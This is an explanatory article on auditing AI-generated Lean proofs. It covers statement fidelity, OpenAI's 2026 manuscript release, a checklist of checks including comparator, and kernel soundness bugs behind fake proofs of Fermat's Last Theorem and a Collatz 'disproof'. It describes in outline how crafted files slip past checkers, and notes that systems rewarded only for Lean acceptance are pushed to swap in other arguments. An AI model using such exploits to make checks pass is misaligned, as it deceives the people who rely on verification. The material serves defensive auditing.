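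The Hodge conjecture, a problem about the shapes that polynomial equations define, is at the other extreme. A proposed Lean statement of it, in a collection of formal conjectures run by Google DeepMind, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Buzzard explains that Mathlib doesn't yet have several of the necessary notions, such as the cycle class map, so they had to be defined first.

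The classification of finite simple groups is in between. This theorem places every finite simple group in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. An AI system from the company Axiom produced a Lean proof, and the statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated code. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, but only about 5,600 of them contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. Many of these define the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. When Buzzard wrote about it in November, he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

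Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. Barring a bug in the checker, a proof does rule out mistakes that make the theorem false. For example, if the code mistakenly described some other group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if a definition on the list were too broad and let in groups that don't belong there, the theorem would become easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake. A human who reads the 5,600 lines should therefore look especially hard for definitions that admit too much. The Hodge code lacks this evidence because it is a statement without a proof.

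### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was supplying Lean code for "many of the proofs" and would add more, but gave no number.

Other people's counts differ:

- On 8 October, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), an article on a French news site, put the number of manuscripts with a Lean-checked main result at 162 of 722, or 22%.
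- On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate.
- On 12 November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and counted 290 theorems with code.

The two October figures probably agree. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, one for each problem, and 162 is 44% of 372 but 22% of 722. Leech and colleagues discuss the 372 problems just before giving their 42%, so it is most likely a share of those. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, also records Lean code by family rather than by individual paper.

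Buzzard's figures are higher, partly because he counted any Lean code. In around 38 of the 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252, still far more than 162, most likely because OpenAI kept adding code during October, as it had promised. A small discrepancy remains, since 45% of 722 is about 325, not 290. Perhaps several papers share the code for one theorem.

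Those 38 cases, about 13% of the total, are easy to overlook. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result, but it isn't the conjecture. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. It had published whatever formal code it had, some of it unfinished. But a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" next to the title could easily conclude that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

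OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. OpenAI had warned in its notes that some of the unformalised results "could have issues". A kernel would have rejected a proof with such a sign error, so the withdrawals, if anything, support the case for formal checking.

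For the papers that do have Lean code, the open question is whether the formal statements match the original problems. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed this as of 10 October. A month later, Buzzard reported that people still hadn't checked systematically, though he had no reason to expect mismatches. A group of specialists would need weeks to read the few hundred statements, many of which use Mathlib's own vocabulary, but this is much less work than refereeing the papers.

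### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

A formal proof can establish the right theorem and still differ from the paper it accompanies. Bastounis and colleagues found this in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI showed that a solution can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow breaks down after a finite time, and published both a conventional paper and a Lean version.

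Their simplest example is from school algebra. A user gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof that used the right factors. The theorem was true, so the Lean code compiled, but the user's argument was still wrong. A system that is rewarded only when Lean accepts its output has a strong incentive to repair or replace the argument it was given.

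Bastounis and colleagues document two such differences in the Navier–Stokes material. One concerns an equation *N*φ = *F* on a two-dimensional torus, where *N* is a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper and the Lean code both bound the first *m* derivatives of the solution φ = *N*⁻¹*F* in terms of the derivatives of *F*:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

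The Lean version is weaker than the paper's because it needs one more derivative of *F*. Both proofs break *F* into waves and add up the contributions. The paper uses just enough derivatives to make the sum converge, and the extra one in the Lean proof makes the terms shrink faster.

The other difference is in a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations must coincide. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure by an expression in one quantity, *B_R*, which measures the size of the difference between the two flows in a region of radius *R*. The Lean bound also involves another quantity, *A_R*, which measures how steeply that difference varies. To prove its bound, the paper cites a theorem about certain operators on the function space *L*^(3/2), whereas the Lean proof works in *L*², where the corresponding fact is easy to prove. A plausible reason is that a formal proof can't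 cite the literature and has to prove whatever it uses.

Neither difference affects the final theorem, because both bounds are intermediate steps and the Lean proof proves the theorem using its own versions of them. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, writing that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They don't claim that the paper contains an error or report a mismatch in the headline statement. OpenAI had described the repository as a formalisation of the paper's results, which doesn't imply that the proofs match line by line.

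They object to using the Lean code as evidence that the paper is correct, and on this point they are right. Mathematicians read papers to reuse the lemmas and methods. Anyone who took the four-derivative bound from OpenAI's paper would be relying on a claim that Lean hadn't checked, at least not in that form. The paper needs a referee like any other, unless its readers take the lemmas from the Lean files instead.

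### A theorem about the limits of translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful automatic translation is impossible in general, and prove a theorem to support this. A textbook might contain a numbered list of polynomials *p_e*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x_k*) with integer coefficients. The author picks one and defines *n_e* as the least natural number *n* for which *p_e*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x_k*) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x_k*. She then sets *r* = 1/(*n_e* + 1) and remarks that obviously (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The identity is trivial, but it presupposes that *n_e* exists.

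A translator who wants to be sure of that has to decide whether

$$\exists n\ \forall x_1,\dots,x_k:\quad p_e(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)\neq 0 .$$

By the theorem, for *k* ≥ 9 no algorithm can decide this for every *e*, even with an oracle for the halting problem (an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will stop). Such an oracle could settle the question for any particular *n*, by determining whether a search for a solution would ever end, but not whether a suitable *n* exists among infinitely many. The proof uses the fact that polynomial equations in nine unknowns can encode the behaviour of any computer program, so the question is as hard as asking whether a program runs forever on at least one input. By adding more alternations of "there exists" and "for all", Bastounis and colleagues get problems arbitrarily high in the hierarchy of undecidable problems.

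Lean won't alert a careless translator to the missing number. Here is a shortened version of their example, with the polynomial *x* + *y* − *n*:

```lean
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)

example : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

Every *n* is the sum of two natural numbers, *n* and 0, so the set in the first line is empty and has no least element. Mathlib's `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set, so *n₀* is 0 and *r* is 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

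The example is good, and a reader who tested the definition (step 3 above) would catch it. The theorem is also correct, but Bastounis and colleagues conclude too much from it when they say that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". A translator doesn't have to know whether *n_e* exists. She can write "if *n* is the least number with this property, then the identity holds for *r* = 1/(*n* + 1)", which makes the textbook's presupposition an explicit hypothesis. Bastounis and colleagues would reply that the textbook asserts the existence of *n_e*, so a faithful translator must refuse when there is no such number. But then the translator has to decide whether the textbook is correct, and no human referee can do that for every *e* either. The theorem rules out a program that gives the right verdict on every possible text. It has no bearing on how often AI systems mistranslate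 ordinary mathematics, for which the benchmark audit and the Meta textbooks are much better evidence.

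## Checking that the code proves that statement

A reader who knows which theorem a file is supposed to prove must still check that the code proves it. For a colleague's file this takes seconds. Lean shows two blue check marks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, and the Lean Language Reference describes them as enough for everyday work. An AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed needs a stricter check. An earlier edition of the manual reserved its strictest, the comparator tool, for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, prize competitions and "unaligned AI". The current edition recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious.

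People worried about this before AI systems wrote proofs. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Mark Adams, who developed the proof assistant HOL Zero, argued that major formal proofs need a rigorous and independent audit, using the proof of the Kepler conjecture as his example. The project's final theorem, in HOL Light, has the form "if A and B, then the Kepler conjecture". A is a collection of inequalities that the project verified in many separate runs, and B is a classification of graphs that it proved in Isabelle. Someone who confirmed only that HOL Light had accepted the final theorem would have missed most of what there was to check.

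### Five checks for an untrusted file

An auditor of an untrusted Lean project can go through these checks in order:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the project in a sandbox | Failed proofs; attempts to damage the auditor's computer | Theorems that bypassed the kernel; added axioms; a changed statement |
| Search the text for `sorry`, `axiom`, `native_decide` and similar words | Gaps that the author left in plain sight | Anything that a metaprogram generates |
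| List the axioms behind the theorem | Unfinished proofs in any lemma it uses; added axioms; reliance on the compiler | Theorems that bypassed the kernel; a changed statement |
| Replay the proof through the kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Corrupted data files; a changed statement |
| Compare the result with a trusted statement, using comparator | A changed statement; corrupted data files | A mistake in the trusted statement; a bug that affects every kernel used; an escape from the sandbox |

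The first four checks are quick on a project of normal size and expose most careless or incomplete work. Only comparator gives much assurance against an author who is trying to cheat.

### Why a successful build is weak evidence

At least three Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem compiled in 2026. One is Anthropic's. Two others are fakes, written to demonstrate a flaw, and each fits on a screen. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, posted one on the Lean community's chat site in January. The security company Trail of Bits published the other in September, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

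A build can succeed on a bad proof because the author's metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel. Lean keeps a table of accepted definitions and theorems, called the environment, and normally adds a theorem only after the kernel has checked its proof term. But Lean also has a debugging option that turns off the kernel check, and low-level functions that can add a theorem unchecked. If a file uses one of these, the build still finishes without an error. Accidental bugs can have the same effect, for example in the code that collects results when Lean checks several proofs in parallel.

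Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* tests this with seven tiny files on the website Go Check Yourself. All seven build successfully. One correctly proves 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. The axiom list exposes two of the six fakes, and replaying the proofs exposes a third, which had skipped the kernel. The other three alter the definitions or types in the statement. Two separate kernels accept them because the theorems are true under the altered definitions, so someone has to read the definitions to catch them.

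A file can also do damage when it is built. In the discussion under Hanson's post, Vlad Tsyrklevich worried less about false theorems than about his own computer. To read a Lean proof properly, people open it in an editor, which runs the file's metaprograms. An attacker could target the reviewers who approve changes to Mathlib and reach everyone else through them. An auditor should therefore build an untrusted project in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, and shouldn't open it in an ordinary editor first.

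### Placeholders and axioms

Searching the source text is crude but quick. Besides `sorry`, the words to look for include `axiom`, `unsafe`, `native_decide` and `implemented_by`, which tells Lean to run different code from the definition it reasons about. Some services that check proofs automatically refuse any file containing `implemented_by`. A clean search is weak evidence that a file is safe, because a metaprogram can produce the same effects without these words appearing in the file. Hits also need checking, since the word may be in a comment and some custom tactics use `unsafe` code legitimately.

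The command `#print axioms` is more reliable because it follows the finished proof through every lemma it uses. For an ordinary theorem it reports at most the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof or something it depends on is unfinished. Any other name is an assumption that the author added. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, wrote on Lean Zulip in December 2025 that he could accept an axiom in place of an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

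A theorem's axiom list can change even when its file doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a recheck of 26 Lean files behind the site's own mathematical pages. Six kernels accepted all of them. But under the newest release of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and the axiom lists for eight theorems now included `Classical.choice`, which their pages had left out. In Lean's library, the proof of a basic fact about equality had been replaced with one that uses the axiom of choice. This is harmless, but a published axiom list should name the version of Lean that produced it.

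A clean axiom list doesn't show that the kernel checked the proof. Lean also prints the list while the author's code is loaded, so a hostile file can interfere with the command. It is safer to read the axioms from a proof export, where the author's code can't interfere, as comparator does.

### Proofs that rely on the compiler

Some proofs need a long calculation, such as checking that a large number is prime. The kernel can do this by unfolding definitions, but slowly. The usual shortcut is the tactic `native_decide`, which runs the calculation as compiled code but adds an extra axiom and requires trusting the compiler.

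The less obvious risk comes from hand-written replacements for library functions. The kernel uses a function's logical definition, while the compiled program runs the replacement, and the two must agree on every input. An author who can supply a replacement can deliberately make them disagree and then prove a contradiction in a few lines.

Trail of Bits found a function in Lean's own library whose logical definition and compiled code disagreed. The function extracts a piece of a string. If the requested piece starts extremely far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The fake proof uses ordinary evaluation to establish that the piece is empty and `native_decide` to establish that it contains some text. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

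Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 has this bug. The company found it while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and a contributor fixed the remaining mismatch between the two definitions five days after the report.

The fake is visible in the axiom list, which contains the three standard axioms and a fourth whose name includes `native_decide`. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Until version 4.28, all `native_decide` calculations shared one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Newer versions create a separate axiom for each calculation, so an auditor can count them and see which theorems they belong to.

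The Lean Language Reference still describes compiled calculations as generally trustworthy inside a well-tested tactic such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers. But independent checkers don't have Lean's compiler, so they can't confirm these calculations. In an AI-written proof of a theorem in pure mathematics, an extra axiom from a compiled calculation is a good reason to ask for a version without it.

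### Replaying the proof, and a file that survived it

After compiling a source file, Lean saves the resulting definitions and proof terms in an `.olean` file. The tool `lean4checker` reads these files in a new process and passes every declaration through the kernel again, without running the author's tactics. If a metaprogram added a theorem to the environment without a valid proof, the kernel rejects it at this stage. With `--fresh`, the tool also passes everything the file imports through the kernel.

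SafeVerify, a community tool built on the same code, runs further checks. It takes a compiled reference file, whose theorems end in `sorry`, and a compiled submission with the proofs filled in. It replays both files, tests whether the theorems match, and allows only the three standard axioms. It does not replay the files' imports unless somebody modifies it to do so, according to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages.

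Hanson's fake proof passed both tools. The file bypasses Lean's type system to create a corrupted number, an object in memory that no legitimate Lean program could produce. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers mishandles this object and accepts two comparisons that can't both be true. Any theorem follows from that contradiction. The proof's axiom list contained only `propext`, so it looked better than the list for most honest proofs.

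Replaying didn't help, because an `.olean` file is close to a copy of the computer's memory. It preserved the corrupted number, and the kernel wrongly accepted the proof again. Comparator rejected the proof because it first writes the proof out as text and then reads the text back in. This turned the corrupted number into an ordinary one, for which the two comparisons don't both hold.

SafeVerify's author released a fix within six hours. The tool was always supposed to forbid `unsafe` definitions, but it checked for them after the replay, which leaves them out. It now checks before the replay. Henrik Böving, who was developing comparator for the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, thought the number was a distraction from the real problem. Somebody with enough skill could craft other `.olean` files with pointers to the wrong places in memory, and the kernel can't guard against all of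 them. In his view, the everyday version of Lean gives up some safety for speed because it assumes well-meaning users, so a checker for hostile proofs shouldn't load `.olean` files at all. This seems right, because SafeVerify's fix stops Hanson's trick and close variants, but a checker that reads memory images still has to trust whoever made them.

Little was at stake in January. Hanson pointed out that the file could in principle have won bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a site that pays for Lean proofs, but the site was still using play money because its developer doubted that it was secure.

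### A comparator run from start to finish

In a May 2025 post on Lean Zulip, Rute called for an official tool of this kind, because the existing ones had no official support and might rely on buggy components. By October, Rute was asking in *FRO's new verifier* (2025) what the Lean FRO's version would do. The FRO wrote comparator with advice from the organisers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, who needed a way to judge Lean proofs written by language models in their competitions.

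An auditor starts by writing down the theorem herself, in a file called `Challenge.lean`:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := sorry
```

The `sorry` is deliberate, because the proof has to come from the other party, who sends `Solution.lean`:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
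  unfold double
  omega
```

Here `omega` is a tactic for linear arithmetic. A short configuration file names the theorem and the axioms that the proof may use:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["double_eq"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, lists the next steps. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as text, then does the same with the solution. The sandbox lets the build read the whole file system but write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files. Comparator then compares every definition the statement depends on, here `double` and the parts of Lean's core library behind it. It checks the proof for forbidden axioms. Finally, it replays the solution through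 Lean's kernel and, if the last setting is on, through nanoda, a separately written kernel.

If everything passes, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only the permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check. Suppose the other party had defined `double n` as `2 * n` instead. The theorem would then be trivial, and Lean would accept a one-word proof. Comparator would reject the submission because the two definitions of `double` differ, even though they are mathematically equivalent. Even an honest author therefore has to copy the challenge's definitions exactly.

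The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The auditor has to trust everything the challenge file imports, usually Mathlib, as well as the project's build settings. She must not have compiled the solution earlier in the same place, since its code could have altered the challenge. She shouldn't run comparator from an administrator's account. The sandbox has to contain the solution's code. It has a known weakness that needs a new version of Linux to fix, and the recommended command includes a workaround. At least one of the two kernels has to reject a bad proof, though errors in kernels do occur and can go undetected by all the checks described here. The challenge also has to express the intended theorem, which comparator can't check.

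Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need extra care. An auditor might leave a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` for the solver to define, and ask for a proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. She wants "true" or "false", but a solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. Comparator accepts this because the name and type are right and the proof is valid. Reservoir therefore warns that someone, possibly a human, must always look at answers of this kind.

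### Running the checks on 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem suits comparator well because Mathlib already contains the statement, so the challenge file needs only one line besides its imports. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote that line and no other Lean code. Claude, the company's AI, produced 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, along with definitions of much of the modern number theory that the proof needs.

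Nobody has to read those definitions to believe the final theorem. If Claude had defined some notion about elliptic curves incorrectly and still reached Mathlib's statement by valid steps, Fermat's Last Theorem would still be proved. In the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, thousands of lines of new definitions are part of the statement. Someone who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the repository, such as its version of Mazur's theorem on elliptic curves, does have to read that result's statement and definitions, and Claude often proved only the special case it needed.

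The build takes the most time and memory. Buzzard writes on Xena that he first tried to compile the code on his own machine and very quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026), his post from the day of the announcement, reports that even there the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He also ran comparator on the proof, which passed.

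Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the proof at over five times the size of Mathlib, so length alone doesn't explain the compile time. The way the code is divided into files may be part of the reason. In a post on the proof's performance, the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files on top of Mathlib's 8,312, with a median of 63 lines against Mathlib's 186. Claude's agents worked on a platform that gives each interesting theorem its own file and separates statements from proofs, so that many agents can work at once. Lean has to load a file's imports before processing it, which probably adds up over so many small files. Later proofs may take less time to check. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a November rerun with 1,000 agents produced a proof one-seventh as long.

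Anthropic also ran the checks itself and found no `sorry` and only the three standard axioms. It lists comparator and nanoda as two independent external checkers, but comparator replays proofs through Lean's official kernel, so only nanoda is independent of that kernel. Buzzard's run is stronger evidence because he wasn't the author, but he used Anthropic's machine, and comparator's guarantee assumes that the proof's author doesn't control the environment. There is no particular reason to suspect tampering here. For a less familiar theorem from a less familiar source, though, an auditor should insist on choosing the computer herself, and many universities have one that is large enough.

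### The same audit in Isabelle

Isabelle has its own version of most of these checks. `sorry` works while someone is editing a file, but a batch build rejects it unless the project turns on the `quick_and_dirty` option. An auditor should therefore check the build settings before trusting a successful build.

Internally, `sorry` is an oracle, which is Isabelle's term for a function that can create theorems without deriving them from the rules of logic. Oracles can also bring in the answers of external solvers. The proof method `eval` uses one as well: it translates a calculation into ML, runs it and accepts the result, much as `native_decide` does in Lean. Isabelle attaches the oracle's name to each theorem it creates, and to every later theorem that depends on it. It keeps these labels even though it discards the proofs. For the small theorem about doubling, the auditor would type

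```isabelle
thm_oracles double_two
```

and expect an empty list.

This command doesn't cover axioms. Authors add those with `axiomatization`, which introduces new constants together with unproved facts about them. Searching for the word finds the ordinary cases, but ML code can add an axiom without using it. The auditor can also have Isabelle list every axiom in a theory, but Isabelle stores definitions such as `double_def` as axioms too, so somebody has to pick the real assumptions out of a long list.

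Isabelle files can contain ML code that runs during the build with the user's permissions, so a sandbox is as necessary as it is for Lean. The LCF design offers some extra protection, because ordinary ML code can't insert an unchecked theorem the way a Lean metaprogram can. But such code can still declare a new oracle or change how Isabelle displays a formula, and outside a sandbox it could overwrite Isabelle's own files.

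The two remaining checks are harder. Isabelle normally keeps no proof to replay, so the auditor either rebuilds everything from source on a clean installation or has Isabelle record proof terms, which takes a lot of memory on a large development. Isabelle also doesn't seem to have an established counterpart to comparator. To do the comparison by hand, an auditor can write the definitions and the statement in her own theory and derive that statement from the submitted theorem. This requires importing the submission, including its notation, so she should check how Isabelle has parsed her statement before relying on the result.

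## Errors found in the proof kernels

Comparator ultimately checks every proof with Lean's kernel, so a bad proof gets through if the kernel accepts it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bad proof that got through. It had no `sorry` and no added axioms, and it also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel that an auditor can enable in comparator as an extra check.

### The Collatz "disproof"

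The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July Kumar published a repository with a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz was a good choice because a counterexample would be sensational but not absurd, whereas nobody would believe a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. Paulson points out that language models had recently become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures.

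*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) gives the timeline. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers. Because `False` has no valid proof, the reduction confirmed that the original result relied on a soundness bug and was not a surprising discovery about numbers. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, and Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO reviewed it. Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day, three days after the false proof became public.

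### The check that was missing

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if one of its constructors takes the new type wrapped inside another type. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, gives the example of a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The kernel's basic rules for inductive types don't cover `List Tree`, so the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a copy of `List` that can only hold trees. It checks `Tree` and the copy together, as two types that refer to each other, and then translates the result back. Breitner had thought that Lean did all this before a declaration reached the kernel.

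The copying went wrong for wrappers with phantom parameters, which are parameters that don't appear in any of the data the wrapper stores. Suppose `Tagged k α` holds one value of type `α` and has a number `k` attached only as a label. If a constructor of `Tree` takes a `Tagged 7 Tree`, the copy stores the tree but drops the 7. The kernel checked the copy, so it never checked the label. Someone could replace the 7 with an expression that wasn't a number, and the kernel would still accept the original declaration containing it. Everything the kernel does afterwards relies on accepted declarations being well typed, and an attacker can derive a contradiction from one that isn't.

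Nobody could trigger this by accident, because if an author types such a declaration into a file, Lean's elaborator checks the label and reports an error. But a metaprogram can skip the elaborator and send the declaration straight to the kernel. De Moura calls the error a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The theory requires every argument to have the right type, but the code did not check this in one place.

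Comparator had stopped Hanson's fake proof in January because exporting the proof as text did not preserve its corrupted number. The Collatz proof instead used a declaration with a badly typed label. This is ordinary data, so the export preserved it, and comparator then replayed it in a kernel with the same bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug can be exploited even against comparator.

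According to the public vulnerability entry, which the security company Rapid7 reproduces, an attacker has to run a metaprogram inside the Lean process, for example by getting someone to build a project. This requirement applies only to creating the bad declaration. The metaprogram doesn't have to be running when comparator checks the export, so a sandbox and a clean process give no protection.

The one-hour fix made the kernel check the types of these arguments. Lean's developers later added a stricter rule that makes the kernel reject any inductive declaration in which the type being defined appears with anything other than its own parameters. That rule reached users on 21 August.

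### Why nanoda accepted it too

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the label, but it had a different bug in how it handled projections. A projection extracts one field from a structure, such as the first coordinate of a pair, and records the name of the structure's type. Nanoda didn't check that this name matched the type of the structure being projected, so it could accept invalid projections.

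The official kernel skipped the place where the Collatz proof had an expression of this kind, while nanoda inspected the expression and wrongly accepted it.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean one. An auditor with the newest nanoda would have seen the proof fail. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available, so several bugs turned up at once. If the model used the public report, the danger is mostly in the days between a bug report and users updating. If Breitner is right, a strong model could find both bugs by itself, and quick updates would help much less.

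A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel. A separate checker therefore adds little protection in the parts that its author copied.

On 1 August, de Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the attack had needed a different bug in each of two programs. He was right about this attack, but within three weeks OpenAI had found a single mistake that was enough to get an invalid proof past both programs.

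### The other bugs of summer 2026

Lean's developers fixed at least six other ways to prove `False` between July and September. The table lists the Collatz bug and the five that matter most here. "Survives export" means the official kernel can still accept the bad proof after comparator has written it out as text, so no hostile code needs to run in the kernel's process.

| Bug | Who found it | Survives export? | Nanoda | Fix |
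| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stray variables in opaque definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Not needed | Released 22 July |
| Unchecked phantom parameters (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar, with AI | Yes | Older version fooled by a separate bug | One hour after the report; released 28 July |
| Unrecognised `Prop` levels | Daniel Selsam, with an OpenAI model | Yes | Rejected it | Released 10 August |
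| Equality answers that depended on earlier queries | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Yes | Rejected it | Released 21 August |
| Data extracted from a proof | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Yes | Fooled | Released 21 August |
| Overflowing reference counter | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Needs a crafted input and at least 18 GB of free memory | Unaffected | Released 21 August |

Hulin's bug became public six days before the Collatz fix and was much less serious. Lean lets an author mark a definition as opaque so that proofs can't look inside it. The kernel is supposed to reject any definition that contains a free variable, a symbol that nothing in the definition introduces, like the *n* in "*n* + 1" when nobody has said what *n* is. It checked ordinary definitions and theorems for free variables but not opaque definitions. According to the Lean Language Reference, a metaprogram can exploit the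 gap only from inside the kernel's process, so comparator was not affected.

After the Collatz report, Selsam, who works at OpenAI, helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes within days. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the problems fixed as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness bug, and two as neither. Only one affected people who used comparator. That bug involved the numbered levels into which Lean sorts its types, with propositions at the bottom. A level can be a formula, and the kernel failed to recognise that some formulas could equal the bottom level. Nanoda caught every mistake in this batch.

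Selsam then reported three more errors, which OpenAI's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) presents them as the main news of the September release, but an emergency release on 21 August had already fixed them. All three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check strangers' proofs but not to those who compile only their own.

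The equality bug came from a shortcut in how the kernel tests whether two terms are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal terms, but it sometimes misses an equality, so it can confirm that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* but not that *a* = *c*. To avoid repeating this frequent test, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal. Once it had confirmed the first two equalities, all three terms were in one group, and the kernel accepted *a* = *c*, which it had previously failed to confirm.

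This can cause a problem even though *a* really does equal *c*. For every inductive type, the kernel also generates a recursor, the principle that lets people define functions and prove theorems by recursion on that type. A recursor's type must agree with its rule for computation. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), a crafted input could exploit the changing answers to get a recursor whose type and rule disagreed, and then derive `False`. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared, and it has started checking the recursors it generates.

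The bug that also affected nanoda allowed data to be extracted from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it has to prevent this. If one proof of *P* contained the value "true" and another contained "false", extracting the values would give true = false. Before allowing an extraction, the kernel tests whether the type is a proposition. For some contrived types it couldn't determine the answer, so the test returned no and the kernel allowed the extraction. The repaired kernel rejects the term when it can't determine the answer.

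This bug could have led an auditor to accept a false theorem even after following all the advice and using comparator, a sandbox and nanoda. Nanoda's code is separate, but two programmers who implement the same rule can easily miss the same edge case. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug.

The last of the three errors was in Lean's runtime, outside the kernel proper. The runtime counts how many places in memory refer to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so a proof that created billions of references could make it overflow. The runtime could then free an object still in use, and an attacker could exploit the resulting corruption to prove `False`. The runtime now freezes the counter before it can wrap around. The August release also moved to a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers,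 because older versions contain errors that can produce wrong results in rare cases.

Trail of Bits' one-page "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September, relied on a mismatch in compiled code and belongs to neither group. The kernel bugs in the table are harder to notice because none of them needs an extra axiom like the one that exposed this proof.

### Stérin's search in March

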